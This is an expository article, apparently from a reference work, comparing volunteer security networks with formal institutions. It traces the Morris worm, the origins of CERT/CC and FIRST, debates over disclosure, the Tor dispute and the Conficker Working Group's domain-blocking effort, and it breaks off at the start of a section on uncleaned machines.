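# Volunteer Networks and Formal Institutions in Responding to Technical Crises

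## What is a volunteer network, and what is a formal institution?

Banks, hospitals, phones and government systems rely on the same few pieces of software for tasks such as encrypting web traffic, keeping logs and unpacking files, so a flaw in that software affects all of them. No single organisation is in charge of repairing such flaws or stopping the attacks that spread through them. Loose groups of experts who know and trust one another do part of this work, as do official bodies with staff, budgets and sometimes legal powers. Both have been involved since 1988, when the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disrupted the early internet. How they divide the work now also matters to people planning for AI incidents, in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm or unauthorised access.

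### One flaw, from discovery to clean-up

Suppose an open-source library called picread, a piece of code that anyone may read, copy and build into other programs, is used by thousands of programs to open image files. Two volunteers maintain it in the evenings. A researcher at a security company notices that a malformed image makes picread write outside its own memory, which lets whoever sends the image run commands on the machine that opens it. A software flaw that an attacker can use, like this one, is called a vulnerability.

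The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, founded in 1988, was the first team set up to handle computer security incidents. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists the phases as discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment. CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* describes five roles: a finder, a reporter, a vendor who makes the product, a deployer who installs the fix, and a coordinator who helps the others work together. One party can fill several roles, and CERT/CC has filled all five at various times.

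The researcher writes to the two maintainers privately. Telling those who can fix a vulnerability before telling the public is called coordinated disclosure. If picread belonged to a large company, the report would go to its product security team. *Cyber Crisis*, a guide from the industry council CSDE, describes this team as assessing and dealing with flaws in the firm's own products. If the maintainers do not answer, or if dozens of vendors have built picread into their products, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC. If many people report the same flaw, somebody has to act as a clearinghouse, a central point that receives reports, removes duplicates and passes them to those who must act.

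The maintainers reproduce the fault, judge how urgent it is, and write a patch, a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Meanwhile, everyone who knows about the fault keeps it secret for an agreed period, called the embargo, which varies widely in length. Distributors of the Linux operating system share such news on a private mailing list, and a contributor to its public counterpart, oss-sec, says they must publish within 14 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other firms' products, gives vendors 90 days, plus 30 more for users to install the patch if the vendor meets the deadline. Schneier (2025) reported in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* that in July 2025 the team also began announcing, within a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected, though not what was wrong with it.

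An embargo makes most sense if nobody else is about to find the same flaw. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* presents security researcher Himanshu Anand's argument that language models have made this unsafe to assume. Some maintainers agree. In an April 2026 exchange quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Tarreau, 2026), Jacob Bachmeyer held that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public. Greg (2026), another participant, objected that dropping the embargo would not get patches written any sooner and would only add interruptions. These points are compatible because an embargo that keeps very little secret may still be worth having if it lets maintainers plan their work.

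On the agreed day, the maintainers publish the patched version with a notice explaining the danger. Other bodies pass the warning on, including CERTs and CSIRTs. Both names refer to a team that handles computer security incidents for a defined group of users, such as a country, a sector or a company. *Calling Out a Cyber Crisis* (Hujanen, Wolbers and van den Berg, 2026) points out that organisations use the labels loosely. A recent European Union directive, NIS2, reserves "CSIRT" for national and sectoral teams. An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) does similar work for a single sector, whose organisations use it to exchange threat information.

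Then thousands of hospitals, banks and shops have to install the new version. For CERT/CC, coordinated disclosure ends here, but some deployers still face the worst part, because a patch doesn't remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. Each victim's own response team, or a firm it hires, has to isolate the affected machines, remove whatever the intruder left and restore normal service.

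### Who counts as a volunteer

A volunteer network is a group of people who respond to a crisis together without a legal mandate, a contract or a standing organisation behind them. Any of the participants in the picread story might also belong to one, including the unpaid maintainers, the salaried researcher and the national CERT, which had a government mandate. A formal institution has a mandate or legal personality (the standing to own property, sign contracts and be sued), as well as staff, a budget and someone it answers to. Hybrid organisations fall between the two. They give a volunteer community permanent staff, money or official backing, as a foundation does when it employs engineers to support unpaid maintainers.

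Most members of volunteer networks are professionals rather than amateurs. The fullest account of these groups is *Secrecy versus Openness* (Schmidt, 2014), a Delft doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with people who fought the 2007 attacks on Estonia's networks and the Conficker worm. Schmidt found that "voluntary" was used in two senses. Some members act on their own, without an employer's involvement. Far more work for organisations with a stake in internet security and seek out community work that is not in their job descriptions. One interviewee worked 40 to 50 hours a week for a technology company and another 20 to 40 on community projects. A second interviewee knew police officers who took holiday and paid their own way to attend meetings.

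Some of these communities admit only people whose jobs let them reconfigure a significant part of the internet. These members bring access to their employers' machines, so the network depends partly on the employers' consent, which is often unspoken. The communities try to stop employers from misusing shared information, and a member whose company publishes data the group marked as not for sharing can expect to be expelled. At least one community has relaxed this rule. In 2012 Microsoft led the seizure of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and a Dutch security firm accused it of exploiting information that community members had shared in confidence. The Microsoft employee in the affected community kept his place. Schmidt's witnesses are insiders who describe their own circles, mostly in general terms rather than incident by incident, so there is reason for some caution about how independent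 of their employers they were.

### Old and new tasks, old and new structures

Decades earlier, sociologists studying floods and tornadoes had faced a similarly confusing mix of professionals and helpers. In 1968, Russell Dynes and E. L. Quarantelli proposed sorting responding groups by whether their emergency tasks are regular or new to them, and whether their structure existed beforehand or formed during the crisis. These two distinctions give four types, which *Organizational Adaptation to Crises* (Dynes and Aguirre, 1976) illustrates with the disaster examples below. The software examples fit loosely, since the scheme was not made for them.

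| Type | Tasks | Structure | In a disaster | In a software crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | Regular | Old | City police direct traffic around a tornado's path | CERT/CC coordinates a disclosure |
| Expanding | Regular | New | Red Cross volunteers run a shelter after a hurricane | A company response team assembles only for critical attacks |
| Extending | New | Old | A construction company digs through debris with its own crew | Domain registries, which normally charge for web addresses, waive their fees to help block Conficker |
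| Emergent | New | New | A city engineer, a civil defence director, a highway official and an army colonel coordinate the response to a flood | The Conficker Working Group forms to contain the worm |

An expanding organisation often exists only on paper until there is an emergency, so the Red Cross shelter counts as a new structure even though the Red Cross is old.

Whether a group is "established" or "emergent" does not depend on whether its members are officials or volunteers. The emergent group in the flood example consists entirely of officials, while the volunteers are in the shelter, doing a regular task. By the same logic, a private mailing list that has handled embargoes for years under settled rules is an established organisation, whoever runs it. A large bureaucracy may even show all four patterns at once in different departments.

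The typology is more useful when combined with an argument about coordination. An organisation can coordinate by plan, with schedules and rules fixed beforehand and sanctions for departing from them, or by feedback, with people sharing new information with their peers and adjusting as they go. Uncertainty favours feedback. Dynes and Aguirre argue that police and fire departments so often refuse unfamiliar tasks in a disaster, and have such trouble using volunteers, because they normally run on plans. Emergent groups, or other organisations that already work by feedback, take on the tasks they refuse. In software, we should therefore expect volunteer networks to appear where the job is new and no institution's plan covers it, and to matter less where the job is routine.

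The expectation may not carry over to technical crises. The evidence for it comes mainly from natural disasters in American communities, where no opponent was monitoring the responders' communications. In *Organizational Communications and Decision Making in Crises*, Dynes and Quarantelli (1976) distinguished disasters, where everyone wants the same outcome, from civil disturbances, where people are in conflict, and expected communication to work differently in the two. A worm whose authors are watching the defenders looks more like a civil disturbance.

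### Four measures

People usually compare volunteer networks and formal institutions on speed, legitimacy, liability and durability. Each of these qualities needs a definition that an observer could check.

Speed is the time a responder takes to complete a given stage, such as from report to patch or from public notice to installation. A single figure for the whole response would hide who caused the delay. Good data exist for one stage, the embargo. Openwall (2026), the security project behind the Linux distributors' private list, logged 139 embargoes from January to October 2026, with a median length of 6.73 days. It logged 79 in all of 2025, with a median of 6.99 days, so the monthly number doubled while the typical length hardly changed.

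Even these figures need interpretation. The longest embargo of 2026 lasted almost 58 days and concerned a report that eventually reached the public list under the heading "AI slop". One of the shortest concerned Dirty Frag, a flaw that let an ordinary user take full control of a machine on all major versions of Linux. That embargo was meant to last five days but ended after about four hours, so everyone downstream lost nearly five days of preparation.

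A responder is legitimate if the people affected by its decisions have reason to accept its authority to make them. We can observe where that authority came from and who can hold the responder accountable. Estonia's national team, CERT EE, belonged to a state agency that reported to a ministry. The communities Schmidt studied answer mainly to their own members, who can expel people, while the public whose traffic they reroute has no say. Gratitude after the event is poor evidence of legitimacy. Dynes and Quarantelli found that organisations tend to justify hasty decisions retrospectively, which is easier when the response has succeeded.

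The third measure is legal exposure, meaning which people or organizations could be sued, fined or prosecuted for acting or failing to act, and what protection they have. The evidence for this is in statutes, contracts and insurance policies. A network without legal personality generally cannot be sued as such, so a claimant would probably sue an individual member or the member's employer instead.

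Durability is whether a responder can keep working after attention, money or key people go. An observer can check who does the work, who pays, and what happens when either leaves. For example, the Linux distributor Gentoo compiled the embargo statistics, followed by Amazon, but then nobody did until Openwall (2023) resumed the work once it had a sponsor. While reconstructing the missing months, Openwall found several reports that had stayed under embargo far beyond the permitted maximum. The list had kept functioning while nobody compiled the statistics, but no one had noticed these lapses.

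### Why a fair comparison is hard

Crises differ in most of the ways that affect a response. Dynes and Quarantelli mention predictability, speed of onset, length of warning and scope of impact, among others. Conficker was a worm whose creators could respond to each defensive move. Log4Shell was a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging component, and a vast number of organisations had to search their own systems for it. If a network did well in one and an agency did badly in the other, differences between the crises may explain more of the result than differences between the responders. People also disagree about which events count as crises. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 was a crisis in the United Kingdom, where it disrupted the health service, but Hujanen and colleagues note that the European Union never classed it as one.

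The two kinds of responder also work at the same time, on the same problem, and with some of the same funding. During Conficker, antivirus firms updated their products for paying customers while the volunteers coordinated. Some of the best technical analysis of the worm came from a research institute with grants from the US Army. In Estonia, CERT EE was the information hub but could not give orders, and companies and public bodies did much of the repair work without telling it. In such cases, asking who did a particular task and how long it took is more promising than asking which side "won".

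Dynes and Aguirre observed that people who review a disaster response tend to assume a military model, with clear orders and orderly channels of communication. These reviewers therefore treat a flood of messages between responders as a breakdown, when the messages may have made the response possible. Reviewers who apply this standard to a volunteer network will mark it down for frequent communication, which it is good at.

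Secrecy may be the most stubborn difficulty. Gathering data on Conficker took about a terabyte a month, but the responders would not tell Schmidt what it cost, because the worm's authors might learn from the figure. Many responders saw government agencies as "lurkers" who read everything and contributed little. Schmidt allows that the agencies may have known far more than they let on, but outsiders cannot tell. Police and industry also cooperate quietly, and deliberately leave few traces. Security firms, however, compete to be first with news of an attack because publicity has commercial value. The public record therefore over-represents successes that somebody had a reason to advertise.

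## How did volunteer responders give rise to the first official response teams?

In 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, government laboratories and research companies, and nobody was in charge of it as a whole. On the evening of 2 November Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released the Morris worm. Staff and students at several universities spent the next two days taking it apart and telling one another how to stop it. Less than five weeks later, the US Defense Department announced the first official team for such emergencies.

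### How the worm spread

The Morris worm ran only on Sun workstations and VAX minicomputers that used a version of Unix developed at Berkeley. *With Microscope and Tweezers* (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), written by two members of the MIT group that analysed the worm, describes how it got in. Sendmail, a program that delivered email, had a debugging mode that let anyone address a message to a program instead of a person, and the program would run with the message as its input. Fingerd, which answered questions about a machine's users, did not check the length of a query, so an overlong one could overwrite memory and make the machine run the sender's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, using a list of 432 words and variations on each user's name, and exploited lists of machines that let one another's users in without a password.

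Each copy of the worm was supposed to check for other copies on the same machine, so that the extra ones would quit. The check had timing flaws and often failed. Copies piled up until the machine could do little besides run them, which is why administrators noticed so soon.

### Two days of parallel work

The times below are Eastern. Most come from the chronology in *With Microscope and Tweezers*. The last is from the National Computer Security Center's *Proceedings of the Virus Post-Mortem Meeting* (1988), which the government held the following week.

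| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wed 2 Nov, 5:02 pm | Morris tests or launches the worm at Cornell |
| About 9 pm | The worm reaches Stanford and the RAND Corporation |
| Thu 3 Nov, 2:28 am | Peter Yee of NASA's Ames centre posts the first warning to a mailing list |
| 3:34 am | Andy Sudduth of Harvard posts an anonymous warning about both sendmail and fingerd |
| 5:58 am | Keith Bostic of Berkeley posts the first fix for sendmail |
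| 11:30 am | The Defense Communications Agency cuts the links between Milnet, the unclassified military network, and the research network Arpanet |
| 9:20 pm | Gene Spafford of Purdue University sets up the Phage mailing list |
| 10:18 pm | Bostic posts a fix for fingerd |
| Fri 4 Nov, 5:45 am | MIT and Berkeley exchange their reconstructions of the worm's source code |
| 6 pm | The worm is "pretty much eliminated", according to the astronomer Cliff Stoll |

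The proceedings put Yee's warning at 11:28 pm on Wednesday, three hours earlier. Somebody probably mixed up the time zones, since 11:28 pm in California is 2:28 am on the East Coast.

The best early warning did almost no good because it arrived late. Sudduth, a friend of Morris's, sent a message listing three steps that would have stopped most of the spread, including repairing fingerd, but it sat on a mail relay whose operators had shut down delivery to keep the worm out. Eichin and Rochlis say it took 26 hours to reach MIT, but the time stamps they reproduce run from 3:34 am on Thursday to 5:59 am on Saturday, just over 50 hours.

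Meanwhile, other people had to find the fingerd flaw for themselves. Ed Wang at Berkeley found it at about 8 am on Thursday and emailed a colleague, who did not read the message until the crisis was over. The MIT group found it at about 6 pm. Two more people found it around the same time and told Spafford and Bostic, who missed its significance in the rush. Bostic's fix went out nearly 19 hours after Sudduth had posted his warning. The volunteers were very quick at analysis but much slower to learn what other volunteers already knew.

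Phage was a remedy for this. Spafford added everyone he had emailed about the worm since that morning, and the list delivered messages almost immediately despite the outages. He did not set it up until 28 hours after the worm's release, though, and before then the groups relied heavily on the telephone and on knowing whom to call. But when MIT called Berkeley before dawn on Friday to swap code, the person who answered Bostic's phone suspected the caller was the attacker. The MIT group gave him a number he could check in a public directory, and he never called back.

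People outside these circles had a harder time. Los Alamos National Laboratory had no Unix expert on site. Its staff received contradictory advice, often passed along by people who did not understand it, and could not tell who had written a given patch or whether it was safe. They got their first patch on Thursday evening. At the Defense Communications Agency, the staff who monitored Milnet and Arpanet saw what looked like routine activity and learned of the worm from callers.

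Eichin and Rochlis argue that sites hurt themselves and others by disconnecting, because they could no longer receive fixes or pass on mail. MIT and Berkeley stayed connected and could work together throughout. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was a partial exception. Its managers cut their outside links early on Thursday but stayed in touch with Berkeley by phone, and had fixes on all their computers by noon. Disconnecting seems to have done the most damage at sites that had no outside contacts to phone.

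### How many machines?

The commonly cited figure of 6,000 computers infected by the Morris worm began as a guess. On Thursday evening, a television crew interviewed two MIT officials, who said that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of MIT's 2,000. Reporters applied the 10% to all 60,000. Some explained the calculation, while others wrote only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines. Seven months later, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, still repeated the number in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), qualifying it with "reportedly".

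Even with other estimates, the evidence doesn't support a figure much more precise than "thousands." Stoll thought that about 1,000 machines had caught the worm by 4 am on Thursday. A Stanford administrator reported that it had reached most of the roughly 2,500 Unix machines on campus, which would mean that one university had a large share of all the infected machines.

### What the officials concluded

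On Tuesday 8 November, more than 75 people met at the invitation of the National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency (NSA). They came from universities, national laboratories, the armed forces, the FBI and the CIA. Eichin and Rochlis noted that no software vendor took part.

The first of the meeting's eleven recommendations was a coordination centre where site managers could report problems and get solutions at any hour. The participants also wanted an emergency telephone system, a response team with members chosen in advance, and a way to check that a patch came from the person named on it. Because anyone who wrote a bad patch might be sued, they asked for a "good samaritan exclusion" from liability. The fourth recommendation was to keep up relations with what they called the computer science "old boy network". According to the National Computer Security Center,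 this network, not government personnel, had analysed and eradicated the worm, and it would support official efforts only if it trusted them.

GAO agreed that university experts had done most of the clean-up. According to a history of the worm published by the IETF, the body that sets internet standards, government and commercial organisations were apparently slow to react. However, every site that made quick progress had the source code for Unix, which gave the universities an advantage that had little to do with being informal. Most commercial operating systems of the time were closed to outsiders, and the same volunteers would have had much less to work with if the worm had attacked one of those.

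Eichin and Rochlis, who attended the meeting, doubted that its recommendations would achieve much. They thought the old boy network had worked because people contacted others they knew and trusted, and that nobody could formalize this.

The next day, a programmer at Purdue told the Phage list that he had made available a disassembled copy of the worm, a listing of its machine instructions. Officials from the National Computer Security Center telephoned several people at Purdue, then someone called the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file. Any infected site could have produced the same listing with little effort. The dangerous version was the reconstructed source code, which someone could have altered and released again, and the volunteers at MIT and Berkeley had already decided to keep theirs private.

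### A team without powers

Senior defence officials held their own review on 14 November. Their memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988), credits the "extraordinary efforts of a few talented people" with preventing a catastrophe. They wanted a national centre, jointly directed by the NSA's security centre and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), with staff on duty around the clock and access to senior decision-makers. They proposed modelling it on a smaller project already under way at Carnegie Mellon University.

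That project was CERT/CC. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had paid for much of the early internet, sponsored it, and the university's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, housed it. *Trusting Infrastructure* (Slayton and Clarke, 2020), the main history of these teams, reports that DARPA and the institute set it up on "a handshake agreement". The press release, which the hacker magazine Phrack reprinted, was dated 6 December 1988. The first emergency call came that same night, according to the team's first director, Richard Pethia, in Claims Journal's *Carnegie Mellon Team has Fought Computer Viruses Since 1988* (2015).

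The press release from DARPA (1988) gave the team a coordinating role. The team would "assist" research users of the internet, put experts in touch with affected sites and with the authorities, and help to identify and repair vulnerabilities. DARPA argued that no single organisation could keep enough expertise in-house for so many kinds of computer, so solutions had to come from "an organized community response of experts". The text did not empower the team to disconnect a site, make a vendor write a patch or investigate a suspect, and the team's responses had to follow DARPA's policies. A notice that DeHart (1989) posted from the institute the following June said the team's mission was to "supplement" the ways informally organised experts already dealt with emergencies.

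In June 1989, GAO found that the internet still had no focal point for security. It welcomed the new response centres but did not regard them as a substitute for one, and it recommended that the President's science adviser bring the funding agencies together to provide policy and direction.

The first staff were not an elite group. By the end of the first week, Pethia had found four people to work part-time. One of them, Mark Zajicek, had a degree in electrical engineering and bioengineering but no background in security. He answered the phone, took notes and passed them to someone who understood the problem. Pethia's administrative assistant, Georgia Killcrece, saw this and decided she could do it too. She eventually became a leader in helping other countries start teams. Most of the staff were unknown to the network that had beaten the worm, so callers had to trust CERT/CC as an institution.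 CERT/CC still drew on that network for expertise. In 1989, Spafford helped recruit Kenneth van Wyk, who ran a mailing list on computer viruses.

### How the model spread

DARPA had presented CERT as a prototype for other computer communities, and the Department of Energy, NASA and the armed forces soon had similar teams. Milnet's operators founded another because their users had no central place to get security fixes, according to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

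Having more teams did not guarantee better coordination. In 1989 a worm called WANK infected computers around the world on a different network, DECnet. Experts at separate sites analysed it independently and made small errors that kept them from realising they all had the same worm. In 1990 eleven teams, nine of them from US government agencies, formed a "CERT System" to share information. They renamed it the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) in 1992 because the old name suggested that Pittsburgh was at the centre. FIRST's press material gives NIST as the secretariat's address, so a government agency was still providing the office. By March 1993 FIRST had 21 member teams, five of them from outside the United States.

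People abroad were breaking into American computers, which gave CERT/CC a practical reason to help foreign teams. In 1991 two hackers in Denmark tried to break into NASA's computers, and the computing centre that ran the Danish academic network worked with CERT/CC and the police to catch them. The network got its own response team that summer. In Australia, hackers used computers at three universities to attack American and European government sites. NASA helped to pay for Australia's internet connection, so the universities had a lot to lose. When their government refused to fund a response team, they started one anyway on a tiny budget. AusCERT (2017), as the team is now called, dates the start of its work to 8 March 1993.

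Japan's team grew out of a working group of network engineers and became a non-profit organisation with ministry funding in 1996. South Korea's team began the same year within a new government agency. Australia and Japan therefore followed the American order, in which practitioners organised first and officials helped later, if at all. In South Korea, the state instead copied the finished model. The model also continued to spread within countries. By 2021 Germany had 13 teams serving its 16 states and another for the federal administration, according to *The Impact of Organizational Structure and Technology Use on Collaborative Practices* (Riebe, Kaufhold and Reuter, 2021).

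### Why official teams still ran on personal trust

By September 1996 FIRST had 59 members, 39% of them commercial. A team might now have to share sensitive details with a stranger who might also be a business competitor. From early on, FIRST's formal rules required an existing member to nominate each newcomer and two-thirds of the steering committee to approve. But getting nominated depended on knowing a member. Barbara Fraser of CERT/CC, for example, met one of the founders of the German academic network's team at a conference in Amsterdam in July 1993 and again at a FIRST meeting a month later, and soon vouched for his team.

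Several of the same people then tried to write down what made a team trustworthy. Their guidelines, which the IETF published in 1998, asked each team to state whom it served, what authority it had and how others could contact it securely. Slayton and Clarke argue that this left the harder part of the problem unsolved, because teams could agree on how to behave and still not be confident that others would do so. When the Melissa virus spread around the world in March 1999, FIRST needed almost four days to collect its members' reports into one summary.

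European teams tried two remedies. The first was EuroCERT, a coordination centre that ran from 1997 to 1999. Some national teams found it too "top-down" and saw it as a competitor, and the teams never agreed on whether it should only pass messages or also work on incidents. After it closed, they chose a more modest service called Trusted Introducer, which checks whether a team follows good practice and then lists it as accredited. It had accredited 48 teams by 2006. Two veterans of the field, whom the teams already knew and liked, designed the service, and their companies won every contract to run it up to 2020, apparently without serious competition.

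The same thing happened with training. Organisers of a two-day European course for new responders added a social event on the Friday evening because participants wanted to get to know one another.

Slayton and Clarke conclude that rules, training and accreditation let teams cooperate on a larger scale than friendship alone would have allowed, but that many of these formal arrangements stayed regional because the friendships and funding were regional. They rely partly on interviews with 17 early leaders, who may overstate the importance of friendship relative to formal procedures. Still, EuroCERT's failure supports their conclusion, as does an observation cited by Riebe and colleagues that a lack of mutual trust kept cooperation low among Germany's first teams. Eichin and Rochlis were therefore about half right, since officials did build institutions around the old boy network but still depended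 on it.

### Bugtraq and the case against secrecy

Some of the people CERT/CC served came to think it had become too cautious. In the early 1990s, system administrators complained that they sent it reports and heard nothing for months. It generally waited for the vendor's patch before publishing anything, and its advisories left out the technical details readers needed to test their own machines. In November 1993, Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list on which anyone could describe a vulnerability in full, whether or not a patch existed. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that attackers often knew about the flaws already and that only publicity would make vendors fix them. The list attracted people who had responded to the 1988 worm, including Eichin (1994), who posted about it there the following October.

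CERT/CC argued in its defence that most administrators could do little with a description of a flaw until they had a patch, while an attacker could use it immediately. CERT/CC also needed vendors to cooperate, and they would be less willing to share information with an organisation that might publish it.

The events of 1988 and 1989 give some support to each side of the debate over publicizing security flaws. Several people had privately told Berkeley about sendmail's debugging mode during an earlier release of its software, but the next release still had it switched on, and the worm used the flaw. GAO described two later break-ins through a known hole. In one, the vendor had not supplied a fix, so public pressure might have helped. In the other, the vendor had supplied a fix, but the site had not installed it.

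Volunteers, like officials, sometimes kept information secret. Those on the Phage list argued over whether to publish the worm's source code, and most of the groups that had reconstructed it decided to explain how the worm worked but keep the code to themselves. CERT/CC eventually adopted a similar compromise, after Bugtraq, which had no authority over it, had in effect changed its rules. In October 2000 it announced that it would normally publish a vulnerability 45 days after receiving the report, with or without a patch, but would not distribute code for exploiting it. It conceded that people who saw no responsible route to publication often felt they had to go public to force a vendor to act.

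### The Tor dispute

People later disagreed about whose side the official team was on. Tor is a network of relays, mostly run by volunteers, that hides its users' internet addresses. In July 2014 the Tor Project, the non-profit behind the software, removed a group of relays that had been used since January to try to unmask people who ran or visited hidden sites. A relay at one end of a connection inserted a signal into the traffic, and a relay at the other end read it, which could link a user's address to a particular site. Two researchers from the CERT division of the Software Engineering Institute had planned to present a cheap way of identifying Tor users at the Black Hat security conference that August. The organisers withdrew the talk after the university's lawyers told them that the university had not approved the material for release.

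In November 2015 the Tor Project accused the FBI of paying Carnegie Mellon at least $1 million for the attack. The FBI called this inaccurate, and the university said it obeyed lawful subpoenas and received no money for doing so. Nobody has proved that the FBI paid for the attack, but in February 2016 a federal judge in Seattle confirmed that the FBI had used a subpoena to get a defendant's address from the institute. The institute had obtained the address during research on Tor funded by the Defense Department. The defendant was accused of helping to run an online drug market.

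With or without the payment, the complaint against the institute is that CERT/CC existed to help software developers learn of flaws and repair them, yet researchers from the same organisation used a flaw to collect information on people who had not agreed to take part. Tor's developers said they had spent months trying to get details from the researchers and received only hints.

In the institute's defence, a court can subpoena a volunteer as easily as a university, and CERT/CC had never claimed to be independent of the state. DARPA's original press release had included investigative agencies among its contacts, and in December 1988 the Secretary of Defense wrote to the Attorney General that the planned national centre would need "significant involvement from Justice and the FBI" (Department of Defense, 1988). These points explain why the institute handed over the address, but not why it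 was collecting addresses. It could collect them because its main sponsor was willing to pay for research on breaking Tor's anonymity as well as for repairing flaws. Someone reporting a vulnerability could not easily tell which of the two a given researcher was working on.

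## What did the volunteers who fought the Conficker worm achieve, and where did they fail?

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008 and joined them into a botnet that its author could command remotely. Nobody has publicly identified the author, who may have been several people. Conficker exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched four weeks before the worm appeared, but the security firm Qualys estimated in January 2009 that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch. The volunteers who formed the Conficker Working Group cut the author off from most of the infected computers but removed the worm from very few.

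Three detailed accounts of the response share some of their witnesses. The Rendon Group wrote *Conficker Working Group* (2011) for the US Department of Homeland Security, which paid for interviews with 15 of the working group's members. The Rendon Group also let members correct its draft and help write its recommendations. Piscitello assessed the response in *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) for his employer, ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, which had itself taken part in the response. At least five of the experts who talked to Schmidt for his thesis had also talked to the Rendon Group.

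### How the worm got its orders

Infected machines in older botnets typically looked for instructions at a few dozen fixed addresses, which defenders had learned to block. A machine infected with Conficker instead calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day. The worm's author could run the same calculation, register any name on the list and leave instructions there.

By Christmas 2008, researchers had analyzed the worm's code and recovered the calculation that generated its lists of domain names, so they could predict the lists. If they registered all 250 names on a list before the worm's author did, infected machines would reach only the defenders' servers. These servers, called sinkholes, recorded which machines connected but sent them no commands. They could not send a program to remove the infection, because the worm accepted only files signed with the author's secret key.

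The defenders had to hold every domain name, because the worm's author needed only one to get through. The security company FireEye had tried this against another botnet, Srizbi, in late 2008. It kept the owners out for about two weeks, but they regained control after it could no longer afford to continue.

Conficker's author made the defenders' task harder with each version. Most responders used the letters below, which skip D because Microsoft used that letter for version C.

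| Version | First seen | Names per day | Domain endings | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Spread through the unpatched flaw |
| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords |
| C | Late February 2009 | 50,000 | More than 100 | Infected machines could pass files directly to one another |
| E | 7 April 2009 | None of its own | None of its own | Reached C machines directly and installed other malicious software |

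Versions A and B together required 500 registrations a day. Schmidt reports that volunteers paid about 60 cents a name on average, which comes to $300 a day. At the same price, version C would have added $30,000 a day, or about $11 million a year.

The number of organisations involved was just as serious a problem. Three companies ran all five endings that version A used, such as .com and .info. Version C used the endings of more than 100 countries and territories, each with its own registry, the organisation that controls who may use names with that ending. The volunteers relied on favours, and they now needed them every day from people they had never met. If 110 registries each blocked their share correctly on 99 days out of 100, at least one would still make a mistake on about two days out of three.

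The longer list also had a drawback for the worm's author. Each machine infected with Conficker C tried only 500 of the day's 50,000 domain names, so a single name the volunteers missed would let the author reach about 1% of those machines that day. A missed name on the list for A or B could let the author reach every machine with that version, which helps explain why many members thought those versions were more important to fight.

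### A group without a budget or a boss

At first, people registered the domain names with their own money. One founding member eventually spent almost $100,000, according to Schmidt. By late January 2009 the security company Support Intelligence was registering 500 names a day, and on 28 January it asked ICANN for help with the cost. Antivirus companies and a domain seller contributed, but Neustar, which ran the .biz registry, thought the arrangement "fundamentally unsustainable" because so much depended on one person.

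Several of those involved agreed on a better arrangement at a conference in Atlanta on 3 February, in which researchers would generate the daily lists of names and the registries would block them. ICANN waived its fees, which nobody had ever asked it to do in an emergency, and most of the companies that handled registrations charged nothing. Microsoft announced the group on 12 February, along with a $250,000 reward for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author.

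The group eventually listed 30 member organisations, including antivirus firms, registries, Facebook, Georgia Tech and the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks botnets. Most core members already knew one another or had an acquaintance in common. One member told the Rendon Group that 80–90% of the names would also be on the list for any similar effort. Some companies assigned staff to the worm, while many other members worked on it at night and at weekends.

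The group had no central finances. About a dozen people, largely self-selected, made the main decisions by consensus. T.J. Campana of Microsoft and then Rodney Joffe of Neustar led them, but neither could give orders. "We couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do," one member recalled. By late March the mailing list had at least 300 people, too many to make decisions together, and the group had split into teams for tasks such as analysing the worm, registering domains and handling the press.

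ICANN contributed most by reaching the country registries before 1 April, when version C would start using its long list of domain names. It had about three weeks to do this, and it had no contractual power over most of the registries and wrong contact details for some. Some registries wanted a court order before they would block any names, although the list changed every day. One accused ICANN of threatening it. The vast majority still cooperated. China's registry, which has close ties to the government, had already agreed in February to cooperate and acted quickly. Some analysts told the Rendon Group that the Chinese registry took over names that belonged to other people without checking them first.

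Elsewhere, volunteers had to investigate any name on the list that somebody already owned. One belonged to Southwest Airlines. Millions of infected machines might have overwhelmed the airline's website on 13 March if it had not redirected the name to a sinkhole. The volunteers also had a few legitimate websites shut down by mistake. According to the Rendon Group, the volunteers restored them promptly after their owners complained, but this account comes from the people who made the mistakes. No regulator reviewed the volunteers' decisions, and the legal position of such a coalition was uncertain.

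### How well did the blocking work?

On 1 April the group and the registries blocked every name on the list, and nothing happened. Nearly all the members the Rendon Group interviewed said they had at least partly succeeded in stopping the worm's author from using the botnet for a major attack.

In March, however, the volunteers failed to register two domain names (three according to another passage of the same study), and the worm's author used the opening to upgrade machines from version B to C. Close to a million machines received the upgrade in all. A week after 1 April passed quietly, the author sent version E to C machines through their direct connections to each other, bypassing the domain names. Version E installed a spam-sending program and fake antivirus software that tried to frighten people into paying, then removed itself on 3 May.

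The worm's author therefore used part of the botnet, probably by renting it to other criminals. The claim of success holds for by far the larger part, the machines infected with versions A and B, which numbered at least five million and apparently received no further orders.

It is less clear how much of this was due to the volunteers. The Rendon Group thought the worm's author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest", and may have been scared by the publicity. The best evidence that blocking made a difference comes from Srizbi, another botnet, whose owners regained control of it once FireEye stopped registering domain names. But the effort also kept skilled people from other work. One member thought that Zeus, a botnet that earned criminals large profits, grew so big partly because "we were all working on Conficker".

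### Millions of machines that nobody cleaned

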